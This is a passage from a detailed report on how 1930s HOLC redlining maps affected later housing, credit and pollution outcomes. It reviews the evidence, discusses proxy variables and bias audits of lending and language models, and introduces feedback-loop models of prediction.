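The housing gaps also lasted for decades. At the lines between C and D areas, home ownership was 3 to 4 percentage points lower on the D side until 1980, and 1 to 2 points lower from 1990 to 2010. The gap in house values grew from 16 log points in 1930 (about 15 percent) to 27 in 1980 (about 24 percent), then fell to 8 in 2000 and under 3 in 2010. At the weighted grid lines, both gaps had mostly closed by 1950.

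The lines between B and C areas matter because almost no Black people lived on either side of them in 1930, so the gap in the Black share that opened there later and peaked in 1970 can't be a continuation of an earlier racial gap. Home ownership was also lower on the C side, by about 5.5 percentage points in 1950 and by 7 to 8 points from 1990 to 2010. This is the main exception to the pattern of gaps fading after 1970. At the low-propensity borders, however, the 2010 gap in home ownership was half as large, at 3.5 points.

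Aaronson and colleagues suggest several reasons why the effect on housing might be larger and last longer at these lines, without settling on one. Lenders may already have avoided D areas, so that a bad grade made more difference to a C area. Developers may also have rebuilt D areas sooner, because the buildings there were older and cheaper to replace. (Whether the laws of the 1960s and 1970s caused the fading is a question for the section on remedies.)

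The researchers tested four outcomes over seven decades, so some results could have looked significant by chance. To correct for this, they multiplied each p-value by four. At the lines between C and D areas, the results for the Black share, house values and rents were still below the usual 5 percent threshold, but the result for home ownership was not (p = 0.077). At the lines between B and C areas, the results for home ownership and house values were below the threshold, but those for the Black share (p = 0.088) and rents (p = 0.097) were not.

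According to the population figures, the Black share rose along the lines between C and D areas because Black residents moved in and white residents left. Along the lines between B and C areas, it rose entirely because Black residents moved in. Aaronson and colleagues think that owners who could not borrow, or whose houses had lost value, spent less on upkeep. The gap in vacancy rates between the D and C sides of low-propensity borders grew from 0.1 percentage points in 1940 to 0.6 in 1990 in the 50 mapped cities with suitable data. This is consistent with neglect, but the change is small and has a wide margin of error.

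### Cities just above and below 40,000 people

Comparing whole cities addresses the concern that the HOLC's agents were simply good forecasters. The HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, and no agent's judgement about a street could affect that cutoff. Aaronson and colleagues compared 27 mapped cities that had 40,000 to 50,000 people in 1930 with 26 unmapped cities that had 30,000 to 40,000. They left out any unmapped city within 50 miles of a mapped one. Comparing whole cities also avoids counting a household twice when it moves across a line on the map.

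Between 1930 and 1980, the share of households that owned their homes rose from 48 to 55 percent in the mapped cities and from 46 to 58 percent in the unmapped ones. The increase was 5 percentage points smaller in the mapped cities. House values and rents also grew more slowly there, and the Black share of residents rose faster.

As a check, the researchers repeated the comparison at a population of 25,000, where no rule applied. They compared 103 cities above that size with 257 below it and found little difference in three of the four outcomes. The fourth, home ownership, diverged in favour of the larger cities, the opposite of what happened at 40,000.

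This is good evidence that something happened to the mapped cities, but with only 53 small cities, a handful of local booms or factory closures could move the averages. The effect of a map in a town of 45,000 may also be a poor guide to its effect in Chicago. The loss in property values that Hynsjö and Perdoni found, which also faded, depends on the same cut-off.

### How much of the gap the maps explain

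A line can have a clear effect and still account for only part of the difference between two neighbourhoods. To calculate how much it accounts for, Aaronson and colleagues measured how far the gap at the low-propensity borders had grown since 1930, then divided that growth by the gap between whole neighbourhoods. In 1950, the Black share was 22.4 percentage points higher in D areas than in C areas, and the low-propensity gap had grown by 3.4 points, or 15 percent of the difference. By 1970, the low-propensity gap had grown by 8.4 points, or 39 percent of a 21.6-point difference.

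| Outcome, 1950 to 1980 | Share of the gap attributed to the maps |
|---|---|
| Black share of residents, D against C | 15 to 30% |
| Home ownership, D against C | 15 to 30% |
| House values, D against C | 40% |
| Home ownership, C against B | about half |
| House values, C against B | about half |

After 1980 the shares drop to between 0 and 20 percent. All the shares depend on the assumption that a grade affected streets in the middle of an area as much as streets at its edge. The grade may have done more harm in the middle, since a family near the boundary could easily look for a house across it.

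On these estimates, at least 60 percent of the difference in house values between C and D areas came from something other than the maps' grades. Much of that could still result from discrimination by employers, landlords or lenders, so it also matters to anyone who trains a model on these neighbourhoods.

### The gap in Birmingham in 1940

Cragun and Barnett (2025), in *The Impact of 1930s Maps of Mortgage Risk on Modern Home Ownership*, reached a more sceptical conclusion from one city, Birmingham, Alabama. They traced its 1940 census blocks by hand, grouped nearby blocks that were one grade apart, and compared home ownership within each group. They tried maximum distances between blocks from 100 to 600 metres. At 500 metres, they had 1,138 blocks for comparing D with C and 332 for comparing C with B.

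Households in the lower-graded blocks were about 10 percentage points less likely to own their homes in 1940. Across all the mapped American cities in Cragun and Barnett's data, the corresponding differences in 2010 ranged from 2 to 13 points. Cragun and Barnett conclude that comparisons using only 2010 data severely overstate the effect of the grades.

That is a serious problem for any study that looks only at modern differences across the HOLC's lines. It also affects *Pockets of Poverty* (Appel and Nickerson, 2016), which used a regression discontinuity, a stricter boundary design that estimates the jump in an outcome exactly at the line. Appel and Nickerson fitted a curve to house prices on each side, as a function of distance from the line, and measured the gap between the two curves at the line. In 48 metropolitan areas, prices in 1990 were 4.8 percent lower on the lower-graded side,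 or about $7,500 per home. Home ownership was nearly 2 percentage points lower.

The method requires everything else to change smoothly across the line. Appel and Nickerson tested this with 1940 data on tens of thousands of city blocks and found no significant jump in rents, racial composition, vacancies or disrepair. But they reported no such test for home ownership, the outcome that differed so much in Birmingham.

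Appel and Nickerson's test for rents also doesn't rule out an existing gap. Rents were 1 percent lower on the lower-graded side, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 percent lower to 1 percent higher. An existing gap of 3 percent would be a large part of the 4.8 percent gap they found in 1990. Aaronson and colleagues, who had individual addresses from 1930, did find jumps in several outcomes at the lines, even within a block of them. The results may differ partly because Appel and Nickerson pooled all kinds of lines, including those between better areas where few Black people lived on either side.

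Appel and Nickerson's other results are consistent with an effect of scarce credit. The price gap in 1990 was roughly twice as large for cities in states where house prices had grown quickly between 1940 and 1960, when many people wanted mortgages and redlining was legal. It was about half as large where prices grew quickly after 1960. An old difference in neighbourhood quality would not obviously produce that pattern.

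The Birmingham finding weakens the main estimates of Aaronson and colleagues much less. They reported 1930 gaps in home ownership of 4.4 points between C and D sides and 4.7 between B and C sides, and designed their comparisons to account for them. Cragun and Barnett also warn against just subtracting the old gap, because housing inequality may have grown everywhere. But a general rise in inequality should also have widened the gaps along the weighted grid lines, and those gaps closed. At the low-propensity borders, there was little existing gap for such a rise to widen.

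Data from one census year in Birmingham can't show whether the 10-point gap would have lasted without the map. They don't show whether the gap was growing or shrinking, and answering the question would require following similar gaps in places with no line. The 1940 census also isn't a true "before" measurement, because the HOLC drew its maps between 1935 and 1940 and the FHA had by then been insuring loans for about five years. Some of the gap could therefore be an early effect of redlining. Most of it probably isn't, because across the cities that Aaronson and colleagues studied, the gap in home ownership between C and D sides hardly changed between 1930 and 1940.

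### The HOLC's line or the FHA's rule

These comparisons across a line cannot separate the HOLC's influence from the FHA's where the two agencies drew the same boundary. Aaronson and colleagues say their estimates combine both agencies' effects in such places. Few lenders saw the HOLC's maps, and the FHA consistently avoided D areas, so much of the effect at the HOLC's lines probably came from the FHA and from lenders who made similar judgements.

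This explanation fits the comparison of cities less well. FHA field offices usually covered a whole state, so the FHA served both the mapped and the unmapped cities. If the maps had no influence, the two groups should have developed alike. Perhaps the HOLC's survey mattered more than the map, since its agents spent time with brokers and lenders in the cities they surveyed and taught them to think in four grades. The difference between the 53 cities may also be partly luck.

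Xu (2022), in *Legacies of Institutionalized Redlining*, compared the FHA's and HOLC's maps of Chicago. Between 1940 and 1980, areas that the FHA excluded from its guarantees fell behind in home values and home ownership. The effects were clearer in the areas the FHA rated worst than in those the HOLC rated worst, as one would expect if the FHA's decisions had more influence on lending. But Xu also found slightly less segregation in the excluded areas during those years, which seems at odds with the rising Black share at the HOLC's lines. From 1980 to 2010, home values in the excluded areas more than recovered, but home ownership did not fully recover and segregation increased. Few FHA maps survive, so the comparison is hard to repeat elsewhere.

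*On the Impact of Federal Housing Policies on Racial Inequality* (Ali, 2022) uses county data on mortgage insurance instead of maps. Ali combined the amount of insurance that the FHA issued in each county from 1935 to 1939 with census records of about 2.9 million household heads from 1920 to 1970. Ali then used a regression to test whether the gap between Black and white households changed more in counties with more insurance.

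Counties with more FHA insurance might also have been growing faster, which could itself affect the racial gap in home ownership. Ali therefore used distance from the nearest responsible FHA office as an instrument, meaning something that affects how much insurance a county got but should not otherwise affect the gap. Counties further from the office did get less insurance. Using this method, Ali found no detectable effect of the insurance on the gap.

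The gap in home values did widen. Raising a county's FHA insurance from the 25th percentile to the 75th increased the gap by about 10 to 12 percent in 1940, 6 to 15 percent in 1960 and 11 to 37 percent in 1970. Each range spans the estimates with and without the instrument. Ali suggests that Black buyers kept buying homes but, with less access to credit, bought cheaper ones.

The instrument would fail if the FHA put its offices in cities where the racial gap was about to widen anyway. Ali found no sign of this in the trend in home ownership from 1920 to 1930. Ali could not run the same test on home values, the outcome that did change, because the census first recorded them in 1930. Ali trusts the 1940 figure more than the later ones, which may also reflect later lending backed by the FHA and the Veterans Administration.

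### When neighbouring places inflate the evidence

All these studies use data about places, and neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. If ten adjacent blocks were built in the same year and house similar families, they provide much less evidence than ten independent blocks would. A formula that treats them as independent gives a standard error that is too small, so a chance pattern is more likely to be mistaken for a real effect.

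The economist Morgan Kelly raised this problem for research on historical persistence in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), which examined 27 studies that link modern outcomes to conditions in the same places long ago. Conley and Kelly (2024) extended the work to 30 studies in a paper with the same title.

To demonstrate the problem, they simulated 250 towns scattered over a square and gave each town two random values, a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". Nearby towns had similar values of each variable, but the two variables were unrelated, so a regression of one on the other should have found a significant result about 5 percent of the time. A result usually counts as significant if its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is about 2 or more. In 38 percent of the regressions the t-statistic passed 2, and in 8 percent it passed 4. A true 5 percent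 test would have required a threshold of 4.4.

Conley and Kelly reanalysed one leading regression from each of the 30 studies with methods that allow for this. Only 2 remained significant at the 5 percent level and 2 more at 10 percent, although most of the original p-values had been around 0.001 or lower. Conley and Kelly write that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand" whether the other 26 effects exist.

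Their paper suggests several checks that anyone can apply to historical data about places:

- Add controls for broad geographic trends, such as a smooth curve in longitude and latitude. Simple versions of these controls were enough to make 11 of the 30 results insignificant.
- Replace the historical variable with artificial noise that has the same spatial pattern, and run the regression many times. About 5 percent of the runs should be significant at the 5 percent level. With the original studies' methods, the median was 27 percent.
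- Replace the modern outcome with a trend plus spatial noise, and see whether the real result stands out from the artificial ones.
- Calculate standard errors from a few large groups of neighbouring places. Small groups do not solve the problem, because each still resembles the one next door.
- Estimate the effect separately in each large region. In two-thirds of the studies, at least one region gave an estimate with the opposite sign.

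The boundary studies are better protected than most because they compare each strip only with the one facing it, which removes broad trends across a city or the country. Aaronson and colleagues also calculated their standard errors by city, and Appel and Nickerson by metropolitan area, which allows for resemblance between neighbourhoods in the same city. In the Birmingham study, however, Cragun and Barnett grouped their errors by clusters of a few adjacent blocks, so their 10-point gap is probably less precise than it looks. The comparison of 53 small cities would also benefit from a test with artificial noise, since cities in the same region often grow and decline together.

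### Pollution and credit scores today

Zhou, Yang and Reich (2025), in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Redlining on Present-day Air Pollution*, accounted for spatial patterns in their estimate, which covered 4,079 graded areas in 69 cities. Earlier work had found more pollution in areas with worse grades, but poor areas may have attracted both low grades and busy roads. Zhou and colleagues treated each neighbourhood's socioeconomic status as an unmeasured factor and inferred it from unemployment, rents and the Black share of the population in 1940. They also fitted a smooth surface over each city to capture other influences that vary by location.

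After these adjustments, redlined areas still had notably higher levels of nitrogen dioxide in 2010, but the difference in fine particles was less pronounced. The result depends on strong assumptions. The three census measures can identify only one hidden factor, and the method requires that one area's grade had no effect on the air in neighboring areas. Zhou and colleagues also say the HOLC's grades directly guided lenders until 1974, but the archives do not support this. Their estimate is better understood as the effect of whatever followed from being in a redlined area.

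*The Long-Run Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps on Place-Based Measures* (Aaronson, Faber and colleagues, 2020) applied the weighted and low-propensity comparisons to credit records from 1999 to 2016. On the lower-graded side of the HOLC's lines, the average credit score was 8 to 9 points lower, on a scale from 280 to 850, and the share of borrowers with subprime scores was about 3 percentage points higher. Credit scores did not exist in 1930, so the researchers could not check for an earlier gap in scores. They could only choose lines with similar gaps, or almost none, in the old census data. If the estimate is right, a 1930s boundary could still have some effect on a lender's decisions through applicants' credit scores, even if the lender never looks at an address.

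## Testing what a model learns from past decisions

A case where the answer is known is a useful place to start when testing whether a model has learned from past decisions. Hynsjö and Perdoni trained a model to copy the HOLC's grades, then used it to estimate the grades' effects.

### A model trained to draw the HOLC's maps

The HOLC's areas varied greatly in size and shape, so Hynsjö and Perdoni laid a regular grid of hexagons over 216 digitised maps. Each hexagon covers about six acres, roughly a city block. They graded a hexagon only if one colour filled at least three-quarters of it, which left about 8 percent ungraded.

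For each hexagon with at least 20 residents, they calculated 47 variables from the 1930 census, including race, rents, house values, occupations, countries of birth and radio ownership. They calculated most of these again for the surrounding 500 metres, the surrounding 1,500 metres, the city and the county, which gave 158 inputs in all.

Hynsjö and Perdoni's random forest contains 500 decision trees, which vote on each hexagon's grade. Each tree sorts hexagons by a series of questions, such as whether the average rent is above a certain amount. The trees differ because every tree trains on a random part of the data and chooses each question from 53 randomly selected inputs. They trained the forest on a random three-quarters of the hexagons and tested it on the rest.

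| Method and inputs | Correct grades in the test set |
|---|---|
| Always guess C, the most common grade | 42.5% |
| Ordered logit, all inputs | 63.4% |
| Random forest, the hexagon's own data | 68.5% |
| Random forest, own data plus city and county | 75.7% |
| Random forest, own data plus surroundings | 89.8% |
| Random forest, all inputs | 91.3% |

An ordered logit is a simpler model that gives each input a fixed weight, adds the weighted inputs into a score and divides the range of scores into four grades. It identified only 28 percent of the A hexagons, compared with 81 percent for the forest. About 92 percent of the forest's errors were off by a single grade.

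### Why the test may flatter the model

Adding data about a hexagon's surroundings raised the forest's accuracy from 68.5 to 89.8 percent. One explanation is that the HOLC's agents graded whole areas, so a sound block in a poor district got the district's grade. They also worried about who lived nearby. *The spatial logic of racial devaluation in the home owners' loan corporation* (2026) finds that, in their descriptions of Chicago, the agents treated Black residents as an inherent threat to property values.

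The other explanation is that the test was too easy. A hexagon has six neighbours, and each had a three-in-four chance of being in the training data. The chance that all six were held out is about 1 in 4,000, so nearly every test hexagon touched at least one that the forest had trained on. Two adjacent hexagons usually have the same grade. Their centres are about 170 metres apart, so the 1,500-metre circles around them overlap by 93 percent. The local averages therefore almost identify a hexagon's location. A forest could learn that a particular combination of averages belongs to a red district in Pittsburgh, then give the right grade to the held-out blocks of that district without learning any general rule.

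A fairer test would hold out whole cities. Hynsjö and Perdoni report no such test in the paper or its appendix. They do report 89.5 percent accuracy in cities of up to 60,000 people, but they had trained the forest on other hexagons in those cities.

The random forest was then used in cities that the HOLC never mapped, where it had no graded blocks nearby to learn from. Its accuracy there is unknown and probably below 91 percent.

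### Comparing mapped and unmapped cities

Hynsjö and Perdoni compared graded areas with similar areas in cities the HOLC did not map. They used 52 mapped cities with 40,000 to 60,000 people and 49 unmapped cities with 30,000 to 40,000 people, each at least 20 kilometres from a mapped city. To estimate the effect of a D grade, they compared areas with a predicted D in mapped cities such as Phoenix with areas with a predicted D in unmapped cities such as Raleigh.

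For each grade, they estimated

Y(i, c, t) = αM(c) + γP(t) + βM(c)P(t) + δX(i, c) + ε(i, c, t)

Y is the outcome in hexagon i of city c in year t. M is 1 if the HOLC mapped the city, and P is 1 in 1940 and 0 in 1930. X contains other facts about the hexagon and its surroundings, and ε is the error. α is the constant difference between mapped and unmapped cities, and γ is the change that affected both. β is the extra change in mapped cities, which estimates the effect of the grade. The preferred version replaces αM(c) with a separate constant for each city.

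The table shows β for 1940. The house values are in logarithms, so −0.081 means about 8 percent lower and −0.056 about 5 percent lower.

| Outcome | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House value (log) | +0.101 | 0.000 | −0.056 | −0.081 |
| Black share of residents (points) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Home ownership (points) | +8.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| House value (log), using the HOLC's actual grades in mapped cities | +0.148 | −0.011 | −0.037 | −0.008 |

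The results for A areas are the least reliable. These areas made up only about 3 percent of the sample, and their home ownership trends already differed between mapped and unmapped cities before the maps existed. The trends matched better in the other grades, but nobody can check the earlier trend in house values, the outcome that fell most in D areas, because the census first recorded them in 1930.

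The loss in house values is also less certain than the main estimates suggest. Hynsjö and Perdoni calculated the margin of error for those estimates by treating a city's records from 1930 and 1940 as independent. When they dropped that assumption, the 95 percent range for house values in D areas ran from about 17 percent lower to 3 percent higher. The rise in the Black share was still distinguishable from zero.

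The last row of the table is a further reason for caution. Hynsjö and Perdoni call their results robust to using the actual grades, but with those grades the loss in D areas almost disappears. That comparison is also flawed, because it sets areas HOLC agents chose against areas the forest chose. Even so, the estimate for house values clearly depends on how one picks the D areas.

The effects in D areas were concentrated in neighbourhoods where at least half the residents were Black. House values there fell by about 12 percent, home ownership fell by 3.7 percentage points and the Black share rose by 4.4 points. D-graded immigrant neighbourhoods showed no clear effect. The researchers also traced individuals from one census to the next, but could match only about 8 percent. White residents of D areas were 3.3 points more likely to leave their neighbourhood by 1940 if their city had a map, but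 Black residents were no more likely to.

Hynsjö and Perdoni used property deeds for later decades and found that the loss in C and D areas lasted until the early 1980s. The estimates for D areas imply that prices were about two-thirds lower in both 1970 and 1980, which is hard to believe after a fall of 8 percent in 1940. The deeds covered only 6 percent of hexagons in 1970 and 11 percent in 1980. Even in 2005, when coverage was much better, the 95 percent range ran from about 49 percent lower to 42 percent higher. The deeds are therefore evidence that the loss lasted for decades, but they don't establish that it ended.

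One effect may have lasted. In 2010 census data, home ownership in low-income D areas was still 5.6 percentage points lower in mapped cities. All these results come from small cities and may not apply to Chicago or New York.

### Why deleting race or the map may change little

A proxy is an input that carries information about something else. A postcode can be a proxy for race or for an old security grade. If lenders delete a variable but keep its proxies, their model's predictions may hardly change.

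Suppose that 30 percent of loans on formerly redlined streets defaulted, compared with 10 percent elsewhere, partly because the lender charged more on those streets. The lender deletes the grade from its records and trains a new model on postcodes. In one postcode, 80 percent of borrowers live on formerly redlined streets. In another, 10 percent do. If nothing else about the postcodes matters, the new model will predict default rates of

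0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 percent

0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 percent

The gap between the postcodes is 14 points, so most of the original 20-point gap has survived. The model also now predicts a 26 percent risk for people in the first postcode who never lived on a redlined street. In general, a model without the grade g estimates

E(y | x) = Σ P(g | x) E(y | x, g)

where the sum runs over all the grades. The deleted grade still enters through P(g | x), the probability of each grade given the remaining inputs x. The better those inputs predict the grade, the less its deletion achieves. The HOLC forest is an extreme case, since the grade was never one of its inputs and it still recovered most of the map.

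A proxy can also be a legitimate predictor. Income is correlated with race in the United States, and it also affects whether someone can repay a loan. Finding that an input predicts race therefore doesn't show that a lender should drop it.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used confidential mortgage applications to study automated underwriting systems that do not take race as an input. These systems were still less likely to approve minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they owned. These differences explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. This is good evidence that unequal treatment of similar applicants accounts for little of the current gap, but it does not explain why credit scores differ between racial groups.

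Automation may also affect loan approvals and prices differently. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that automated underwriting is associated with smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in their cost.

### Thin credit files

A credit score can put a group at a disadvantage by being less accurate for its members, even if their scores are not too low on average. The score may be less accurate because they have had fewer chances to borrow. Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied this in *How Costly is Noise?*, using credit reports for 50 million American consumers.

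Suppose the average applicant has a creditworthiness of 0, a lender approves anyone it estimates at 1 or more, and a particular applicant's true value is 2. A sensible lender combines the applicant's score with the average, giving the score more weight when it is more precise. If the score gets a weight of 0.8, the estimate will typically be 1.6 and the lender will approve the loan. If the score is noisier and gets a weight of only 0.4, the estimate will typically be 0.8, and the lender will turn away a good borrower even though it has used its information correctly.

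To measure the noise, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky the rejected applicants were. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, but nearly all had another loan. The researchers checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. This partly solves the problem of missing outcomes, although someone may keep up with a car loan and still struggle with a mortgage.

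They then calculated the AUC of a widely used credit score. The AUC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score's AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether a better algorithm would close the gap. They trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. Using separate models for each group made no real difference, and neither did giving minority applicants more weight in training.

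Differences in the length of people's credit files, their past defaults and the kinds of loan they had held explained about half of the overall gap. Adding data on payday loans, which ordinary credit reports often omit, did not reduce the rest. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two.

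Blattner and Nelson also simulated a mortgage market in which the score was as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else. The minority approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. The simulation assumes a competitive market in which lenders just break even, so the 8-point figure is less certain than the difference in AUC.

They suggest the name "credit score hysteresis" for a possible cycle in which people who cannot get credit have thinner files, which make their scores noisier and new credit harder to get. A past refusal could then affect later decisions even if no lender remembered it. But their data run from 2009 to 2017, and they did not follow families from redlined areas, so they have not shown that redlining produced today's thin files.

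### Valuing houses from past sales

An automated valuation model estimates a house's price from its features and recent sales of similar houses nearby, so it can reproduce prices that past lending restrictions lowered.

*Predicting the Past* (Bhaskar, Hajra and colleagues, 2025) explains that American property-tax assessors in the early twentieth century estimated what a building would cost to construct, rather than working from sales. They used published tables of features such as bedrooms and brick walls. Many market appraisers did much the same. The FHA's 1936 manual instead gave more weight to a neighbourhood's racial and social make-up than to the features of the house.

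Bhaskar and colleagues recovered these older values for Hamilton County, Ohio, which includes Cincinnati. They hired people to read the handwritten property cards for more than 12,000 homes, then used software to read about 50,000 more. Most of the values date from 1933. The researchers also trained a regression to estimate values from building features where no scanned card exists.

A house's past assessed value gives an investigator something to compare with a modern valuation. Suppose two houses were each assessed at $5,000 in 1933 and are still in similar condition, but a model now values one at $300,000 and the other at $180,000. The difference must have arisen since 1933 or come from something the assessors ignored, such as location. It could reflect redlining, but also a new highway or a factory closure.

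Checking the model against actual sales would not reveal the problem. A model that predicts the lowered prices exactly will get a perfect score.

### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Banks are also testing large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text rather than on a lender's own files. Researchers have audited these models with paired tests, in which two applications are identical except for a sign of the applicant's race. Investigators have long used the same method to catch estate agents who steer buyers of different races to different areas. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) cites an earlier audit that found GPT-4 steered home seekers in this way. When the model had no information about a home seeker's race, its recommendations were most like those it gave to white people.

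In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) applied the method to mortgages. They took 1,000 real applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. In other runs, they replaced the stated race with a name that most Americans associate with Black or white people, or with a city that has a high or low Black population. The table uses results from slides that Bowen and colleagues prepared for a conference in January 2026.

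| Sign of race | Difference in approvals, Black minus white (points) | Difference in interest rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | −8.5 | +0.35 |
| Name | −1.3 | +0.10 |
| City | −0.3 | +0.06 |
| Stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | about 0 | +0.14 |

The difference in approvals by city is too small to distinguish from zero. The city test comes closest to testing for redlining but is the hardest to interpret, because cities with more Black residents may differ in other ways that affect lending risk.

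The researchers found similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. All are now several generations old, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current models. The researchers also don't expect banks to hand underwriting to an ordinary chatbot.

A separate comparison used 1,000 loans whose repayment was known. When GPT-4 Turbo was not told the borrower's race, it suggested interest rates 0.06 points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and down payments, a difference that could be due to chance. When it was told, the gap was 0.43 points. Withholding race worked fairly well here, probably because the short prompt contained few proxies for it. Bowen and colleagues add that Black and white borrowers had similar rates of late payment, so risk did not justify the higher suggested interest rates. The sample was too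 small to settle this, since the margin of error includes a late-payment rate for Black borrowers anywhere from 7 points lower to 9 points higher than for white borrowers.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no racial gap in the outputs of a newer and smaller model, Google's Gemma 3. The study used 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model's approvals and its confidence in them were about the same for both names.

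Tripathy and Buckmann then examined the model's internal calculations. The difference between applications with Black and white names grew as the calculation went on but did not affect the answer. When they artificially strengthened this difference partway through, many decisions reversed. The effect was stronger in one racial direction than the other, and in another model, Qwen2.5, the opposite direction had the stronger effect. A paired test that finds no difference shows that a model treats two names alike under the conditions tested, but the model may still contain information about race that could affect decisions in other conditions.

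Neither audit shows that a model learned its behaviour from redlining. A language model's training text includes mortgage law, news reports and online arguments as well as histories of discrimination, and a paired test can't separate their influence.

### Traces of redlining in street photographs

Even a model given only photographs can pick up differences between neighbourhoods that follow the old maps. In *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence*, Howell, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 19,480 Google Street View images from 1,145 small census areas around Phoenix. The model described visible features such as the condition of buildings and pavements, then used these descriptions to estimate the local poverty rate and the share of land under tree cover. The researchers ran each image through the model five times and averaged the answers.

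GPT-4o's poverty estimates were 0.58 standard deviations higher in formerly redlined areas than in the comparison areas. The gap was 0.64 in the census survey and 0.23 in estimates from an older image model, which only measures how much of a picture shows trees, buildings or road. Howell and colleagues think GPT-4o did better because it could use signs such as disrepair, which the older model doesn't measure.

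The study shows how hard it would be to remove the pattern from a model that uses images. An insurer that deleted addresses and race but kept photographs of houses would still have much of the information. The study does not show that redlining caused the poverty. Phoenix had few areas with better HOLC grades, so the researchers added similar areas the HOLC had never graded to the comparison groups. When they allowed for the influence of neighbouring areas, the gap in the census survey fell to 0.35.

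### How to test a lender's model

An investigator can begin by training the lender's model twice on the same records, once with suspect variables such as postcodes, old valuations and the lender's past risk ratings, and once without them. Retraining matters because blanking out an input in a finished model leaves the weights on the other inputs unchanged. If removing the suspect variables improves predictions for people in formerly redlined areas a lot, they were affecting those predictions.

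If the predictions hardly change, either the variables did not matter or other inputs have replaced them. To tell which, the investigator can train a second model to predict the old grade from the remaining inputs. The investigator should test this model on whole cities left out of its training, to avoid the weakness in the test of the HOLC forest. If it predicts the grade well, the data still contain strong proxies.

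The investigator next compares the model's scores for real applicants who live close to either side of an old boundary, then changes only the address on each application to one across the line and runs the model again. Suppose predicted default is 2 points higher on the D side, but moving an application across the line changes it by only 0.2 points. Most of the gap must then come through other inputs, such as credit files. As with the boundary estimates in the previous section, the results are clearest at lines where the two sides were almost the same in 1930. Repeating the test at randomly drawn lines shows how large a gap to expect by chance.

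The investigator should then compare the predictions with repayment, since agreement with past approvals may only show that the model has copied them. If people from redlined areas repay more often than others with the same predicted risk, the model overestimates their risk. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) applies a related test to a financial technology company by comparing loan prices with the lender's expected returns. It finds racial and gender gaps that risk does not explain, even though the pricing algorithm did not use race or gender. The test covers only prices offered to approved applicants, so it would not detect any unfair refusals.

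Average repayment can be a misleading test of whether a lender holds two groups to the same standard, because the groups may contain different mixtures of safe and risky borrowers. If a lender approves everyone below a 10 percent risk of default, one group's approved borrowers might average 3 percent and another's 6 percent. It is better to compare borrowers who only just got a loan. Blattner and Nelson identified such borrowers from the dates of Community Reinvestment Act examinations, because banks approve more loans in poorer areas shortly before an examination. Among the extra borrowers, 6.9 percent of minority borrowers and 6.3 percent of others defaulted, so they found no sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

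A model can pass this test and still carry forward an old decision, because it will correctly predict any defaults that high interest rates caused. Comparing borrowers who got the same terms reduces this problem, but it doesn't remove the effects of earlier loans on the borrowers' savings or credit files.

A model that fails any of these tests treats people differently in a way that correlates with an old decision. This does not prove that the decision caused the difference, which may predate the decision or come from other policies. It also does not prove a feedback loop, because the model's predictions may never have changed any training data.

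## Modelling how predictions shape later training data

Mathematical models can show when an old prediction's influence would fade and when it would keep renewing itself, but they can't show that a feedback loop has occurred at a particular bank. Most recent work on the question builds on *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict.

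### A price that causes defaults

Suppose a lender predicts that a fraction θ of the borrowers in an area will default, and charges more interest the higher θ is. Even at its lowest price, 5 percent of borrowers would default. Higher prices push others into arrears, so the area's default rate is

0.05 + 0.5θ

The lender first predicts that 30 percent of its borrowers will default, perhaps based on an old appraiser's rating, but only 20 percent do. It fits its next model to those loans, predicts a 20 percent default rate and lowers the price of its loans.

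| Round | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 15% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 11.25% |
| In the long run | 10% | 10% |

When the lender predicts 10 percent, the prediction matches the outcome, so retraining doesn't change it. If the lender starts too low, at 2 percent, successive rounds of retraining raise the prediction to 6, 8 and 9 percent, and it continues toward 10 percent.

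The loop has doubled the area's underlying risk, from 5 to 10 percent. The lender is unlikely to notice, because its predictions are now accurate. But the original 30 percent rating now has almost no effect, because the distance from 10 percent halves in every round and is less than 0.2 percentage points after seven rounds. Any lender that set prices this way would end up at 10 percent, even if it had never seen the old rating.

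Stronger feedback adds more risk and makes the prediction slower to settle. If a prediction of θ led to a default rate of 0.05 + 0.9θ, the prediction would settle at 50 percent, ten times the underlying risk, and its distance from that level would take almost seven rounds of retraining to halve. The effect of the starting prediction would still fade completely.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues use a distribution map, D(θ), to describe how the population responds to a model. θ stands for all of the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases, both inputs and outcomes, that results from deploying the model. The map can therefore include applicants who change their behaviour to get a better score as well as borrowers who default because of the price. In the example, θ is a single number, and a fraction 0.05 + 0.5θ of the population D(θ) defaults.

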